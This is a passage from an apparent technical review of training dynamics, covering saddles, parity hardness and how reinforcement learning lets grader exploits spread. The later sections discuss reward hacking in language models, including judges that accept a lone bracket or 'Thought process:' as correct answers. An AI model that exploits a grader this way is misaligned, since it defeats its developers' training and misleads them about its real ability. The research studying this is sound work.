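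Jacot and colleagues found a drawback to large starting weights when they trained linear networks to fill in the missing entries of a matrix with a simple underlying pattern. Networks with large starting weights did no better on the missing entries than guessing zero for all of them, whereas networks with small starting weights found the pattern. They conjecture that training from very small weights visits a series of saddles, each with one more independent pattern in the weights than the last, but they prove only the first part of this path.

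*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) extended the escape law to networks with smooth activations such as tanh and GELU. The escape time depends on the number $r$ of layers that start small, at a scale $\varepsilon$, not on the total depth. The time to the first escape doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ for $r=1$, grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$, and like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r\geq3$. In all three cases, it is inversely proportional to $\Gamma = \lVert\mathbb{E}[yx]\rVert$, the strength of the linear correlation between the inputs $x$ and the answers $y$.

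The law therefore applies only when $\Gamma$ is above zero. Some targets have no linear correlation with any of their inputs, and for these gradient descent has a more fundamental problem than small starting weights.

### Gradients that hardly depend on the answer

The standard example is parity, the odd-or-even task from the first section. If each of the $d$ input bits is written as $+1$ or $-1$, the answer is the product $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i\in S}x_i$, where $S$ is the unknown subset of bits that determine the answer. Knowing all but one of the bits in $S$ gives no information about the answer.

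Parities over two different subsets of the $d$ input bits agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the $2^d$ possible targets are all uncorrelated with one another. A learner that gets one bit of the subset wrong therefore scores no better than one that guesses at random.

This has a direct consequence for the gradient. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope along a parameter $\theta_j$ is

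$$\mathbb{E}\left[f\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\chi_S\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}\right].$$

Only the second term depends on the subset, and it is the correlation between the target parity and a fixed function, $\partial f/\partial\theta_j$. The $2^d$ parities are mutually uncorrelated, and the function's squared correlations with them add up to its mean square, so their average is that mean square divided by $2^d$. Summing over the parameters gives the bound in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*: the variance of the gradient across parities is at most $G^2/2^d$, where $G^2$ is the mean squared length of the gradient of the network's output. The argument doesn't depend on the network's architecture.

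For $d=30$, the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no more than $G/33{,}000$. Averaging over a batch of $B$ examples leaves sampling noise of up to about $G/\sqrt{B}$, so a batch would need around a billion examples, which is also the number of possible inputs, for the signal to stand out. In the same paper's experiment, a network with one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU neurons learned parities of random subsets for small $d$, but did no better than guessing at around $d=30$. Adam's rescaling would not have helped, because it would have enlarged the noise along with the signal.

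*The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) studies the same difficulty for families of targets that are almost pairwise independent, so the difficulty does not require exact parity.

### The statistical-query bound and its limits

Michael Kearns, a computer scientist, proved a more general limit in the 1990s. In Kearns's model, the learner chooses a function of the input and the label and receives its average, accurate to within some tolerance, instead of seeing individual examples. A gradient computed over the whole dataset fits this model because each component is an average over examples. Kearns proved that no such learner can learn every parity on $n$ bits with a number of queries polynomial in $n$, unless the tolerance is smaller than one over any polynomial.

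In the proof, an adversary answers every query with the average of the true answers over all parities. For a yes-or-no query, the true answers vary so little between parities that this average is within tolerance for nearly all of them. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each query rules out less than one parity in $10^{24}$, so almost all parities would still be possible after a trillion queries.

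Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown subset, so Gaussian elimination can quickly find the subset from slightly more than $n$ examples. Averaging destroys the information that elimination uses. The bound therefore applies to gradient descent only if the gradients are imprecise enough to behave like averages with errors.

*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows how the power of SGD depends on the batch size $b$ and the precision $\rho$ to which the computer rounds gradients. If $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, SGD is no more powerful than a statistical-query learner. If $b$ is below $1/(8\rho)$, SGD on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, including Gaussian elimination. At a precision of 1/1,024, the first result applies to batches of well over a million examples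 and the second to batches of fewer than 128. How powerful SGD is at batch sizes in between is an open question.

The positive result relies on networks built for the purpose, whose gradients reveal individual training examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD can learn parities in polynomial time from small batches, given a specially constructed starting point that doesn't depend on which subset of input bits defines the parity. Neither result gives much reason to expect an ordinary network with random initial weights to succeed.

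Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that one version of the bound for gradient methods holds only for certain adversarial errors, not for every small error. The hardness also applies to the family of parities as a whole, so a single parity may be easy to learn if the designer knows the subset in advance. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* mentions that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the bits.

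### Tree tensor networks

Kearns's bound shows that gradient descent must fail on some parities, but not what in the loss landscape stops it. It could get trapped in bad minima. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) largely ruled out that explanation in the model they studied in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*.

The model is a tree tensor network. Inputs enter at the leaves of a tree, each node combines what it receives and passes a short list of numbers up to its parent, and the root produces the output. Every node is multilinear, meaning its output is linear in each input when the others stay fixed. The simplest node multiplies two numbers. If each node has only one input, the tree is a chain and the model is a deep linear network.

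With more inputs per node, the model can compute logical functions. Furman and colleagues represent the bit 0 as $(1,0)$ and the bit 1 as $(0,1)$. A node with two input bits $a$ and $b$ has a table of adjustable weights $W_{a,b,c}$. The node becomes an AND, OR or exclusive-OR gate if $W_{a,b,c}$ is 1 when $c$ is the gate's correct output for $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. A tree of these gates can compute any logical formula that uses each input once. That includes parity on any subset, so Kearns's bound applies to the model as it does to ordinary networks.

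Furman and colleagues assume that some setting of the weights computes the target exactly, and they average the squared loss over all inputs. Their main theorem is that every local minimum of minimum norm is a global minimum, with zero loss. A setting has minimum norm if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. In a product of two weights, for example, 0.5 × 0.5 has minimum norm but 0.25 × 1 does not. The theorem holds for every target that the tree can compute, including parities.

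Gradient flow that starts at minimum norm stays there, so the condition is less restrictive than it might look. A penalty on the squared weights also draws gradient flow towards minimum norm exponentially fast. But without a penalty, a random start generally doesn't satisfy the condition exactly. Jacot and colleagues note that in linear networks, where the corresponding condition is that adjacent layers balance, a random start almost surely violates it.

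For all other settings, Furman and colleagues prove the weaker result that from any point with a loss above zero, a continuous path leads to a strictly lower loss without the loss ever rising along the way. The path may end above zero loss, in which case another such path starts there. Gradient flow need not follow these paths, as the two-parameter example from Sun and colleagues showed.

### The saddle in parity

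If local minima do not stop gradient descent, the remaining candidates are saddles. Furman and colleagues prove that a critical point other than a global minimum can occur only where some connection in the network carries fewer independent numbers than it could. They then examine one such point for the parity of all $n$ bits, on a balanced binary tree whose $n/2$ leaf nodes take two bits each.

At this point every weight is ½. Each leaf node outputs $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ whatever its bits are, and the root gives "odd" and "even" equal scores. Suppose that a small change to the weights makes all the leaf nodes but one respond to their bits. The output still ignores the last two bits, and a function that ignores even one bit has no correlation with the parity of all of them, so the loss doesn't fall. The loss can start to fall only when all $n/2$ leaf nodes and the root have changed together.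 Since the gain is a product of these small changes, moving a distance $s$ from the saddle lowers the loss by at most

$$C\,s^{\,n/2+1}$$

for some constant $C$ and small enough $s$. In the terms Furman and colleagues use, the saddle has order at least $n/2$. With 64 bits, halving the distance reduces the largest possible gain by a factor of $2^{33}$, about 8.6 billion. They conjecture that the true order is $n-2$, which would mean that every node has to change at once, and numerical checks at 4 and 8 bits agree.

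This is like the product example, but with a required combination instead of a required product. It doesn't fully explain why parity is hard. The result describes how flat the landscape is at one point, not how close training comes to that point or how long it stays there. It also applies to a single known target, whereas Kearns's bound applies to an unknown subset. Furman and colleagues present degenerate saddles only as a possible source of the difficulty. They add that flatness may not be enough to stop noisy training, because there is no barrier and noise could move the parameters out by chance, unless the way out is also rare.

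Furman and colleagues verified the theorem on minimum-norm local minima, and the theorem that other critical points occur only where the network is below full capacity, in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They used AI models to write the formal proofs, and in the process found and repaired a gap in the case where the target is zero everywhere. The formal proofs don't cover the parity saddle or the path that never rises, which relies on parts of algebraic geometry that would have been much harder to formalize.

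Unlike an ordinary network, the model has no activation functions. Each input also enters the tree at only one place, whereas an ordinary network sends every input to many neurons and reuses intermediate results. Furman and colleagues show that spurious minima can appear if one drops the assumption of minimum norm, an exactly computable target, squared loss or a tree without loops. ReLU networks have spurious minima, as the previous section described. The model still shows that a target can be as hard to learn as parity in a landscape where bad minima play little or no part.

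### Targets that pay for partial solutions

Most of what networks learn is evidently easier than parity on a large unknown subset. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, identified one reason. Some complicated targets contain simpler pieces of themselves, and a network can learn these first and build on them. Compare two functions of four bits hidden among $d$, each bit written as $\pm1$:

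$$h_1 = z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_3z_4, \qquad h_2 = z_1z_2z_3z_4.$$

$h_1$ and $h_2$ depend on the same four bits and contain the same four-way product. In $h_1$, though, $z_1$ alone helps predict the output. Once the network responds to $z_1$, the term $z_1z_2$ makes $z_2$ easy to detect, and the later terms do the same for $z_3$ and $z_4$. In $h_2$, the bits don't help predict the output until the network has found all four.

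Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned this into a measure called the leap. The leap is the largest number of new variables that any one term of the target adds, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 1 for $h_1$ and 4 for $h_2$. They conjecture that SGD on fresh examples needs about $d^{\,\text{leap}-1}$ steps, or about $d$ steps if the leap is 1. With $d = 100$ bits, that is on the order of 100 steps for $h_1$ and a million for $h_2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

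Even one intermediate step can greatly shorten training. A single product of eight bits has a leap of 8, so with $d=100$ learning it should take around $10^{14}$ steps. Adding the product of the first four bits to the target reduces the leap to 4 and the estimate to around a million steps. In a simulation with 100 bits, Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 300 neurons on a sum of products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits. The loss fell in four stages, with a plateau before the network learned each new group of bits.

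The general formula is still a conjecture, and it allows for a negligible set of exceptions. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, using a modified SGD that trains the layers separately. The target must depend on a fixed number of variables, and their proof of the staged descent requires each leap to be at least as large as the one before.

### Progress that the loss does not show

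Gradient descent can learn a single product of a few bits, though slowly. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parities, where the unknown subset has only $k$ of the $n$ bits. They tested 10, 20 and 30 bits, with $k$ from 2 to 4, on ordinary ReLU networks, small transformers and several less common designs. Every combination of size and design learned the parity perfectly within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs, given a suitable learning rate and, for a few designs, a large enough batch. The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, which is close to the best that a statistical-query learner can do.

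The earlier failure also involved about 30 bits, but there the subset could be any of about a billion. With $k=3$ there are only 4,060 possible subsets, and dividing $G^2$ by 4,060 instead of a billion leaves a signal that training can detect.

In most of the networks, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then jumped. The evidence suggests that this was not a random search that eventually got lucky, although it looks like one. A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs of one setup did. Runs from the same starting weights took similar times even when they saw different examples. Much wider networks also did not keep learning faster, as they would if the extra width added more random searchers.

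Barak and colleagues found a small but consistent signal in the gradient. One example is a single ReLU neuron with every input weight equal to 1 and a loss that rewards agreement with the parity. The slope along weight $i$ is, apart from its sign, the average of $\chi_S(x)\,x_i$ over the inputs that switch the neuron on. Multiplying by $x_i$ cancels bit $i$ if it belongs to the subset, leaving a parity of $k-1$ bits, and otherwise gives a parity of $k+1$ bits. The neuron switches on when most of the bits are $+1$, and a majority vote correlates more strongly with parities of fewer bits. With 101 bits and $k=4$, the slope has size 0.00040 for the four relevant weights and 0.000012 for the other 97. Telling the two groups apart reliably takes on the order of 100 million examples.

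The relevant weights therefore grow steadily while the error hardly changes. Barak and colleagues proved this for a simplified network that splits the input bits into $k$ groups, computes a linear function of each group, and multiplies the results. Under gradient flow, the relevant weight in each group obeys $dw/dt = w^{k-1}$, the same equation as in the early phase of the product example. This weight must outgrow all the irrelevant weights in its group before the predictions improve, so for $k\geq3$ the network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49%. With a small, fixed training set, sparse parity can also produce grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy.

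### Training on the intermediate steps

Designers can also change the objective so that it rewards partial solutions. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* describes an experiment in which each example is a set of $k$ small pictures of a line, and the network must tell whether the number of upward-sloping lines is odd or even. When the loss depended only on the final answer, training slowed rapidly as $k$ grew, until it made no progress even with 20,000 steps. After a term for the slope in each picture was added to the loss, the network did much better with only 2,500 steps.

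Kim and Suzuki proved a sharper version for a simplified transformer. The network finds the parity of $k$ bits by writing out a chain of two-bit parities, similar to a language model's written reasoning, so 16 bits take 15 steps. If the loss scores only the final answer and $k$ grows in proportion to $d$, suitably chosen tiny errors in the gradient prevent any algorithm with polynomially many steps from learning the parity. But the network learns the whole task in one gradient update if the loss scores every intermediate parity and training supplies the correct earlier steps. Each step then requires picking only one pair from a few hundred or a few thousand, and the right pair is easy to identify from the gradient.

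This transformer is far simpler than a language model. Its feedforward layer already converts a pair of bits into their parity, so the model only has to learn which positions to combine. Training also requires known intermediate answers. Kim and Suzuki show that the network can learn without being given the correct earlier steps during generation, in a number of updates that grows only logarithmically, if it checks its own intermediate steps for consistency on extra data. However, the loss still measures the error in those steps. In reinforcement learning, the model may rarely sample a rewarded output, and partial solutions may receive no reward.

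The same change removes the plateau from the product example. Score every partial product along with the full one:

$$L = \tfrac12\sum_{m=1}^{n}(1-w_1w_2\cdots w_m)^2.$$

With ten weights at 0.1, the slope along $w_1$ is about 1 in size, up from a billionth. As $w_1$ grows, the slope along $w_2$ becomes large, then the slope along $w_3$, and so on. The whole sequence takes at most tens of units of time, compared with 12.5 million before. The network still has ten weights and can end at the same solution, with every weight equal to 1. Neither version of the loss has a wall between the start and that solution. How long gradient descent takes to get there depends on whether parts of the solution lower the loss before the whole is in place.

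## How reinforcement learning changes the landscape

In the training described so far, someone supplies the correct answers. Most of the exploits that worry safety researchers arise in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own outputs and a grader assigns each one a reward. The loss is minus the average reward over these outputs. An output that the model almost never generates hardly affects that average, however high its reward would be. This creates a plateau like those in the last section, but with a different cause.

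### Why an output's pull depends on its probability

A model's distribution over outputs is called its policy. For a fixed prompt, let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ and $r(y)$ its reward. Training tries to raise the expected reward $J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y)-J\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

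Subtracting $J$ doesn't change the gradient, because the terms $\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ add up to zero. The difference $r(y)-J$ is the output's advantage. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so the policy gradient method averages over a sample of outputs. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the updates look like supervised learning on the model's own answers.

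The factor $\pi_\theta(y)$ remains even without sampling. In the simplest policy, each output has its own adjustable number, a logit $\theta_y$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Under gradient flow each logit then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y)-J\big),$$

a formula that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) use throughout *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. An output with a probability of one in a million gets a millionth of the push that a near-certain output with the same advantage would get.

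### An intended answer and an exploit

Suppose there are two outputs, an intended answer with reward 0.6 and an exploit with reward 1.0, and let $p$ be the exploit's probability. The expected reward, $0.6 + 0.4p$, rises all the way from the intended answer to the exploit, without a dip, local maximum or saddle point.

The gap between the two logits grows at the rate $0.8\,p(1-p)$, and so

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 0.8\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

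One factor of $p$ comes from the policy gradient and the other from the softmax, where a given change in a logit moves a small probability only slightly. While $p$ is small, $1/p$ falls by 0.8 per unit of time, so the exploit takes about $1/(0.8p)$ units to take over. That is 125 units if $p$ starts at 0.01 and 1.25 million if it starts at 0.000001. Halfway through those 1.25 million units, the exploit's probability has only doubled, to 0.000002.

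Supervised training on a written example of the exploit would be far quicker. It raises $\log p$, whose gradient is $\nabla p/p$, and dividing by $p$ cancels the factor that makes rare outputs slow to learn. The exploit would go from a probability of one in a million to even odds in about 7 units. *RL2ML* (2026) gives the weight on $\nabla p$ as 1 for ordinary reinforcement learning and $1/p$ for maximum likelihood. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the likelihood as an expansion whose first term is expected reward. When successes are rare, the remaining terms matter most.

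### Improbable outputs and middling rewards

In a real model, outputs share parameters, so training on one output also changes others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a linear policy, in which the logit of each output $y$ is the dot product of a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$ with $\theta$. The analysis uses this policy in place of a neural network and assumes exact gradients and a single prompt.

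They compare two training runs from the same start. One uses the true reward. The other uses a proxy that is wrong only on some set $Z$ of outputs, which might be the exploits. If

$$\pi_{\theta_0}(Z) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}},$$

then up to time $T$ the two policies never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in the probability they give to any set of outputs. Here $\pi_{\theta_0}(Z)$ is the starting probability of the wrongly scored outputs, $\Delta$ is the largest scoring error and $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector. In words, if the wrongly scored outputs are rare enough at the start, training for a given time ends up almost where it would have with correct scores. One might put this down to sampling, which would seldom come across such outputs. But an exact gradient includes every output, and the rare ones still barely count.

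However, for a starting probability of one in a million, with $\Delta = B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the guarantee covers just under one unit of time. In the two-output example, the exploit takes more than a million units to reach a probability of 0.01. The guaranteed time is much shorter because the bound has to hold for any feature vectors, including cases where a common, well-rewarded output resembles the exploit. In those cases, training on the common output also raises the exploit's logit, even while the exploit is too rare to contribute anything itself.

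Shang and colleagues also show that an output with a middling reward can slow the policy's shift to one with a higher reward. If the example also includes a failure with reward 0, and the policy starts with the failure and the intended answer at about a half each and the exploit at a tiny $p$, the failures pull the average reward down to 0.3. This gives the intended answer a positive advantage, and it is common enough for its logit to climb quickly. The exploit's logit hardly moves, and since the probabilities must add up to one, its probability shrinks. Solving the equations approximately for small $p$ shows an exploit that starts at one in a million falling to about two in 100 billion before it recovers. The time the exploit needs to take over now grows like $1/p^2$, from about 1,500 units at a start of 0.01 to about 160 billion at one in a million.

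The theorem covers perpendicular feature vectors of length one and a start where the best output is much rarer than the middling one. If $p_\star$ is the starting probability of the best output, getting close to the best reward takes at least on the order of $p_\star^{-14/13}$ units. If the middling output instead gets the lowest reward, it takes at most on the order of $p_\star^{-1}$. The difference grows without limit as $p_\star$ shrinks, so a middling output can delay the policy for arbitrarily long, though the delay is finite for any fixed $p_\star$. At one in a million, the two powers differ only by a factor of about 3, but the first is a lower bound, and the true delay can be far longer, as the example shows.

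Shang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The policy first concentrated on the output with reward 0.8 and stagnated there. It stayed there longer when the best output was rarer at the start. When they lowered the 0.8 reward to −1, the policy moved directly to the best output. They found similar results with sampled gradients.

The delay can help the designers when the intended answer earns a middling reward and an exploit earns the highest, because the policy stays on the intended answer for longer. It can also hurt them, since a policy that settles on a bad output with a middling reward takes longer to reach a better one.

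Shared features can make the delay permanent. When the feature vectors of the best and the middling output point in partly opposite directions, each update towards the middling output also makes the best one less likely. Shang and colleagues prove that the policy may then never reach the best output. When the two vectors are similar, the middling output need not hinder learning, and when they are extremely similar, rewarding it may even be necessary.

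That result is relevant to the advice to reward partial solutions, which greatly shortened the plateaus in supervised training. Shang and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to satisfy two formatting constraints. One reward scheme gave half a point for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave a full point only for satisfying both. When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, training with half points could result in it satisfying only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward taught it both. When the constraints started out about equally likely to be satisfied, both schemes tended to work. But for some uneven pairs, half points succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

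Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. A small network could cross a maze for a reward of 1 or retreat to an easily reached safe square for 0.4. Within a few updates, two standard methods produced a policy that always retreated and never solved a maze. With one of them, this happened at every retreat reward they tried of 0.3 or more, while at 0.1 the policy stopped retreating altogether. They prove that as one outcome's probability approaches 1, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the combined probability of all the others. Bonuses for keeping the policy random did not help.

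### Certain to arrive, but when?

For a policy with one logit per output, no barrier permanently blocks exact gradient ascent. Alekh Agarwal and colleagues proved in 2019 that it always converges to the best policy, and Mei and colleagues built on that proof to show how fast. After $t$ steps, the expected reward is within $1/(c^2t)$ of the best possible, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best output has at any point in training. If all $K$ outputs start with equal probability, the gap is at most $5K^2/t$. Even a ten-token answer from a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens has about $10^{52}$ possible forms, so this bound is too loose to be useful for language models.

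The starting point greatly affects training time, even with only three outputs. In Mei and colleagues' example, the outputs have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, and the policy gets close to the best possible policy in about 100 steps. Swapping the 5% and the 1% increases this to more than 7,000 steps.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) proved that delays can be even worse in tasks with many steps, in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*. They built a chain of situations with at most three possible actions in each. The time to learn the right action in one situation is at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time for the situation two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if an early situation takes 100 gradient steps, the situations two, four and six places later take at least about 1,000, 32,000 and 5.6 million. This happens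 even with exact gradients and all actions equally likely at the start. The chain is an artificial worst case, but it shows that extreme delays don't require an improbable starting point.

Those theorems assume a separate logit for every action. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves one that applies to language models in general. It uses the reward variance, which measures how far rewards spread across the outputs the policy produces. If $V$ is the average variance over the training prompts at the start, raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least on the order of $V^{-1/3}$. Low variance makes the objective flat and keeps its higher derivatives small, so the slope cannot steepen quickly.

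In the two-output example, the variance is $0.16\,p(1-p)$. A rare exploit adds almost no variance, however large its reward. The bound is again loose. For an exploit with a probability of one in a million, it gives about 180 units of time, ignoring constants, while the true time is 1.25 million.

Razin and colleagues tested the idea on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained it with several reward models, which are networks that predict human preferences, after putting all their scores on the same scale. Reward variance at the start of training had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the training reward after one pass through the data, and of 0.83 with the gain in the reward they treated as true. One reward model ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave them similar scores, and training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with less accurate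 models whose scores varied more. The correlations come from only a handful of reward models, but their direction agrees with the theorem.

Shang and colleagues note that initial variance is higher when a middling output keeps its reward, so low initial variance doesn't explain why the policy gets stuck on that output. The variance collapses later, once the policy has concentrated on it.

Other update rules escape faster from the same point. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) analyse a rule that, in its extreme form, ignores every output with a below-average reward. The failures then no longer raise the probability of the middling output, and the bound on the escape time grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds. So part of the delay comes from the update rule, not the landscape. Their proof assumes that the logits don't share parameters, and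 they give a counterexample where they do. Their rule still recovered faster than the ordinary one in a small neural network. Razin and colleagues consider two older remedies impractical for language models. Natural policy gradient would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, and rewarding randomness often makes no noticeable difference when there are so many possible outputs.

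### Lucky samples and group normalization

Actual training uses samples, so it can sample a rare exploit early. The effect of that sample depends on how the method weights it. GRPO, a widely used method, draws a group of $G$ outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If $k$ of the outputs succeed and the rest fail, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives. A single success gets $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.6 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64. The size of the reward gap cancels out, so if one output finds the exploit and the others all give an intended answer with reward 0.60, the exploit gets the same advantage whether its reward is 0.61 or 1.0.

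In the two-output example with groups of 8, a step size of 1 and an exploit with a probability of one in a million, the exploit appears once in 125,000 groups on average. In all the other groups, the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and the policy doesn't change. When the exploit appears, GRPO multiplies its odds by 1.94. RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, multiplies them by 1.11. After the exploit first appears under GRPO, its next appearance takes about half as long on average. The exploit takes over after an average of about 260,000 groups under GRPO and 1.3 million under RLOO, though any particular run may need far fewer.

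With very large groups the effect would be far stronger. Davis and Recht show that common methods all climb some increasing function of the success probability. Applied to the example, with the exploit as the success, this gives the following times to reach even odds:

| What the method climbs | Starting at 0.01 | Starting at 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, $0.6+0.4p$ | 135 | 1.25 million |
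| $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ (GRPO, very large groups) | 10 | 1,000 |
| $\log p$ (keep only successes, very large groups) | 3 | 7 |

An increasing function of $p$ adds no hills or valleys to those of $p$, so on a single prompt these methods differ in the size of the gradient but not its direction. Davis and Recht stress that none of these methods helps if the model never produces the rewarded output.

Groups used in practice are too small for the table's fast rows to apply to rare exploits. A group gives no signal when all its outputs succeed or all fail, which happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026). At $p = 0.01$ and $G = 8$, 92% of groups give no signal. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that when successes are rare, the group estimate makes their advantage too small. At a success rate of one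 in a million, the advantage should be 1,000, but a group of 8 can never give more than 2.6. As long as $p$ is well below $1/G$, the waiting time still grows like $1/p$, with a smaller constant.

Group normalization can also weaken an exploit. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO was consistently harder to exploit than RLOO because dividing by the group's standard deviation diluted the exploit's extreme reward. In a group of 8, GRPO gives a lone exploit an advantage of 2.6 whatever its margin over the other outputs, while RLOO gives it the full margin. Both findings are therefore consistent, since GRPO amplifies an exploit whose margin is below 2.6 and dampens one whose margin is above it.

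### Where the starting probability comes from

The wait depends on how likely the exploit is before reinforcement learning begins, which for a language model is set by earlier training. Pretraining is supervised, so the gradient that makes a piece of text more likely does not shrink when the text is improbable. If pretraining on descriptions of an exploit raises the model's probability of using it from one in a million to one in a hundred, the wait in the two-output example drops from 1.25 million units to 125.

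Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with fine-tuning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with another language model judging the answers. Such judges sometimes accept a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Only 19 of 174,760 responses sampled from the original model matched any of 14 such patterns, and the model learned no exploit in 300 steps of GRPO. Lyu and colleagues then added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning, each in 0.3% to 4% of the examples, and repeated the GRPO training. This time, 12 of 33 runs developed an exploit.

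In all 12 cases, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest product of two rates measured beforehand, how often the model wrote it and how often the judge accepted it. The number of steps it took to spread was roughly inversely proportional to that product, much as the two-output example predicts. The winning patterns had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by the time they spread, so one lucky sample wasn't enough. Exploits spread only on hard problems, where an accepted exploit was often the only success in its group and so got about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems.

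An exploit that is already common spreads quickly. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of outputs that used the exploit from 56% to 98% within 320 sampled responses. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs without the added examples, the model had not learned an exploit after 76,800 responses.

The starting probability does not fully determine how soon exploits take over. For *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and noted when at least half of a model's outputs exploited the grader. Some models that exploited more often at the start took longer to reach that point. Sampling more outputs per prompt made models reach it sooner, as did moving from easy problems to hard ones. Repeated runs with identical settings also reached it at different times. Exploits found on one prompt can spread to others, which calculations for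 a single prompt do not capture. Deng and colleagues made training last almost twice as long before exploits took over by changing only the order and frequency of the problems.

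## Whether networks that solve a task in different ways are separated by barriers

The low-loss paths described so far mostly join networks that probably solve their task in the same way. Training favours whichever feature is easiest to learn, so two classifiers trained on the same photographs tend to rely on similar features. An exploit and the intended behaviour differ in mechanism, meaning the features or internal algorithm used to produce the answers. Networks that fit the same data through different mechanisms are therefore a better guide to whether a barrier would keep training from moving between an exploit and the intended behaviour.

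### A planted cue

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, built pairs of networks that solve the same task in different ways. They added a box of 3 × 3 pixels to the photographs in CIFAR-10, and its position indicated the class. A network trained on these images learns to use the box instead of the object, because the box is easier to learn. A network trained on the original photographs learns to recognize the object, and it does just as well when a box is present. Both networks therefore fit the images with boxes.

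To find out what a network relies on, Lubana and colleagues change one feature of the input at a time. Two networks count as mechanistically similar if the same changes leave their losses unaffected. The test sets had the box in the position that indicates the object's class, no box, a box in a random position, or the correct box on a photograph of a different object.

Researchers easily found a curved low-loss path between two ResNet-18 networks, one that classified images by the boxes in them and one that classified them by the objects. The straight line between the networks crossed a barrier, even after the researchers relabelled the neurons. Accuracy held steady along the curve only on the kind of images used to find it. It changed on the other test sets, as it must if only one of the two networks relies on boxes.

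A network with four weights shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes

$$f = a_1u\,x_{\text{object}} + a_2v\,x_{\text{box}},$$

and that in training both signals always equal the correct answer $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The object-reading solution has $a_1=u=1$ and $a_2=v=0$, and the box-reading solution has these values swapped. Halfway along the straight line every weight is ½, so the output is only half of what it should be, and the loss (half the squared error) rises to ⅛. But on the curve $a_1=u=\cos t$, $a_2=v=\sin t$, the output is $(\cos^2t+\sin^2t)\,y = y$ and the loss is zero throughout.

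Along the same curve, the share of the answer that comes from the box grows from 0 to 1. If the box appears in random positions, so that $x_{\text{box}}$ has the wrong sign half the time, the loss on those inputs is $\sin^4t$, which also rises from 0 to 1, while the training loss stays constant. In this example, no barrier separates the object-reading solution from the box-reading one, but the training loss also has no slope along the curve to move gradient flow from one to the other.

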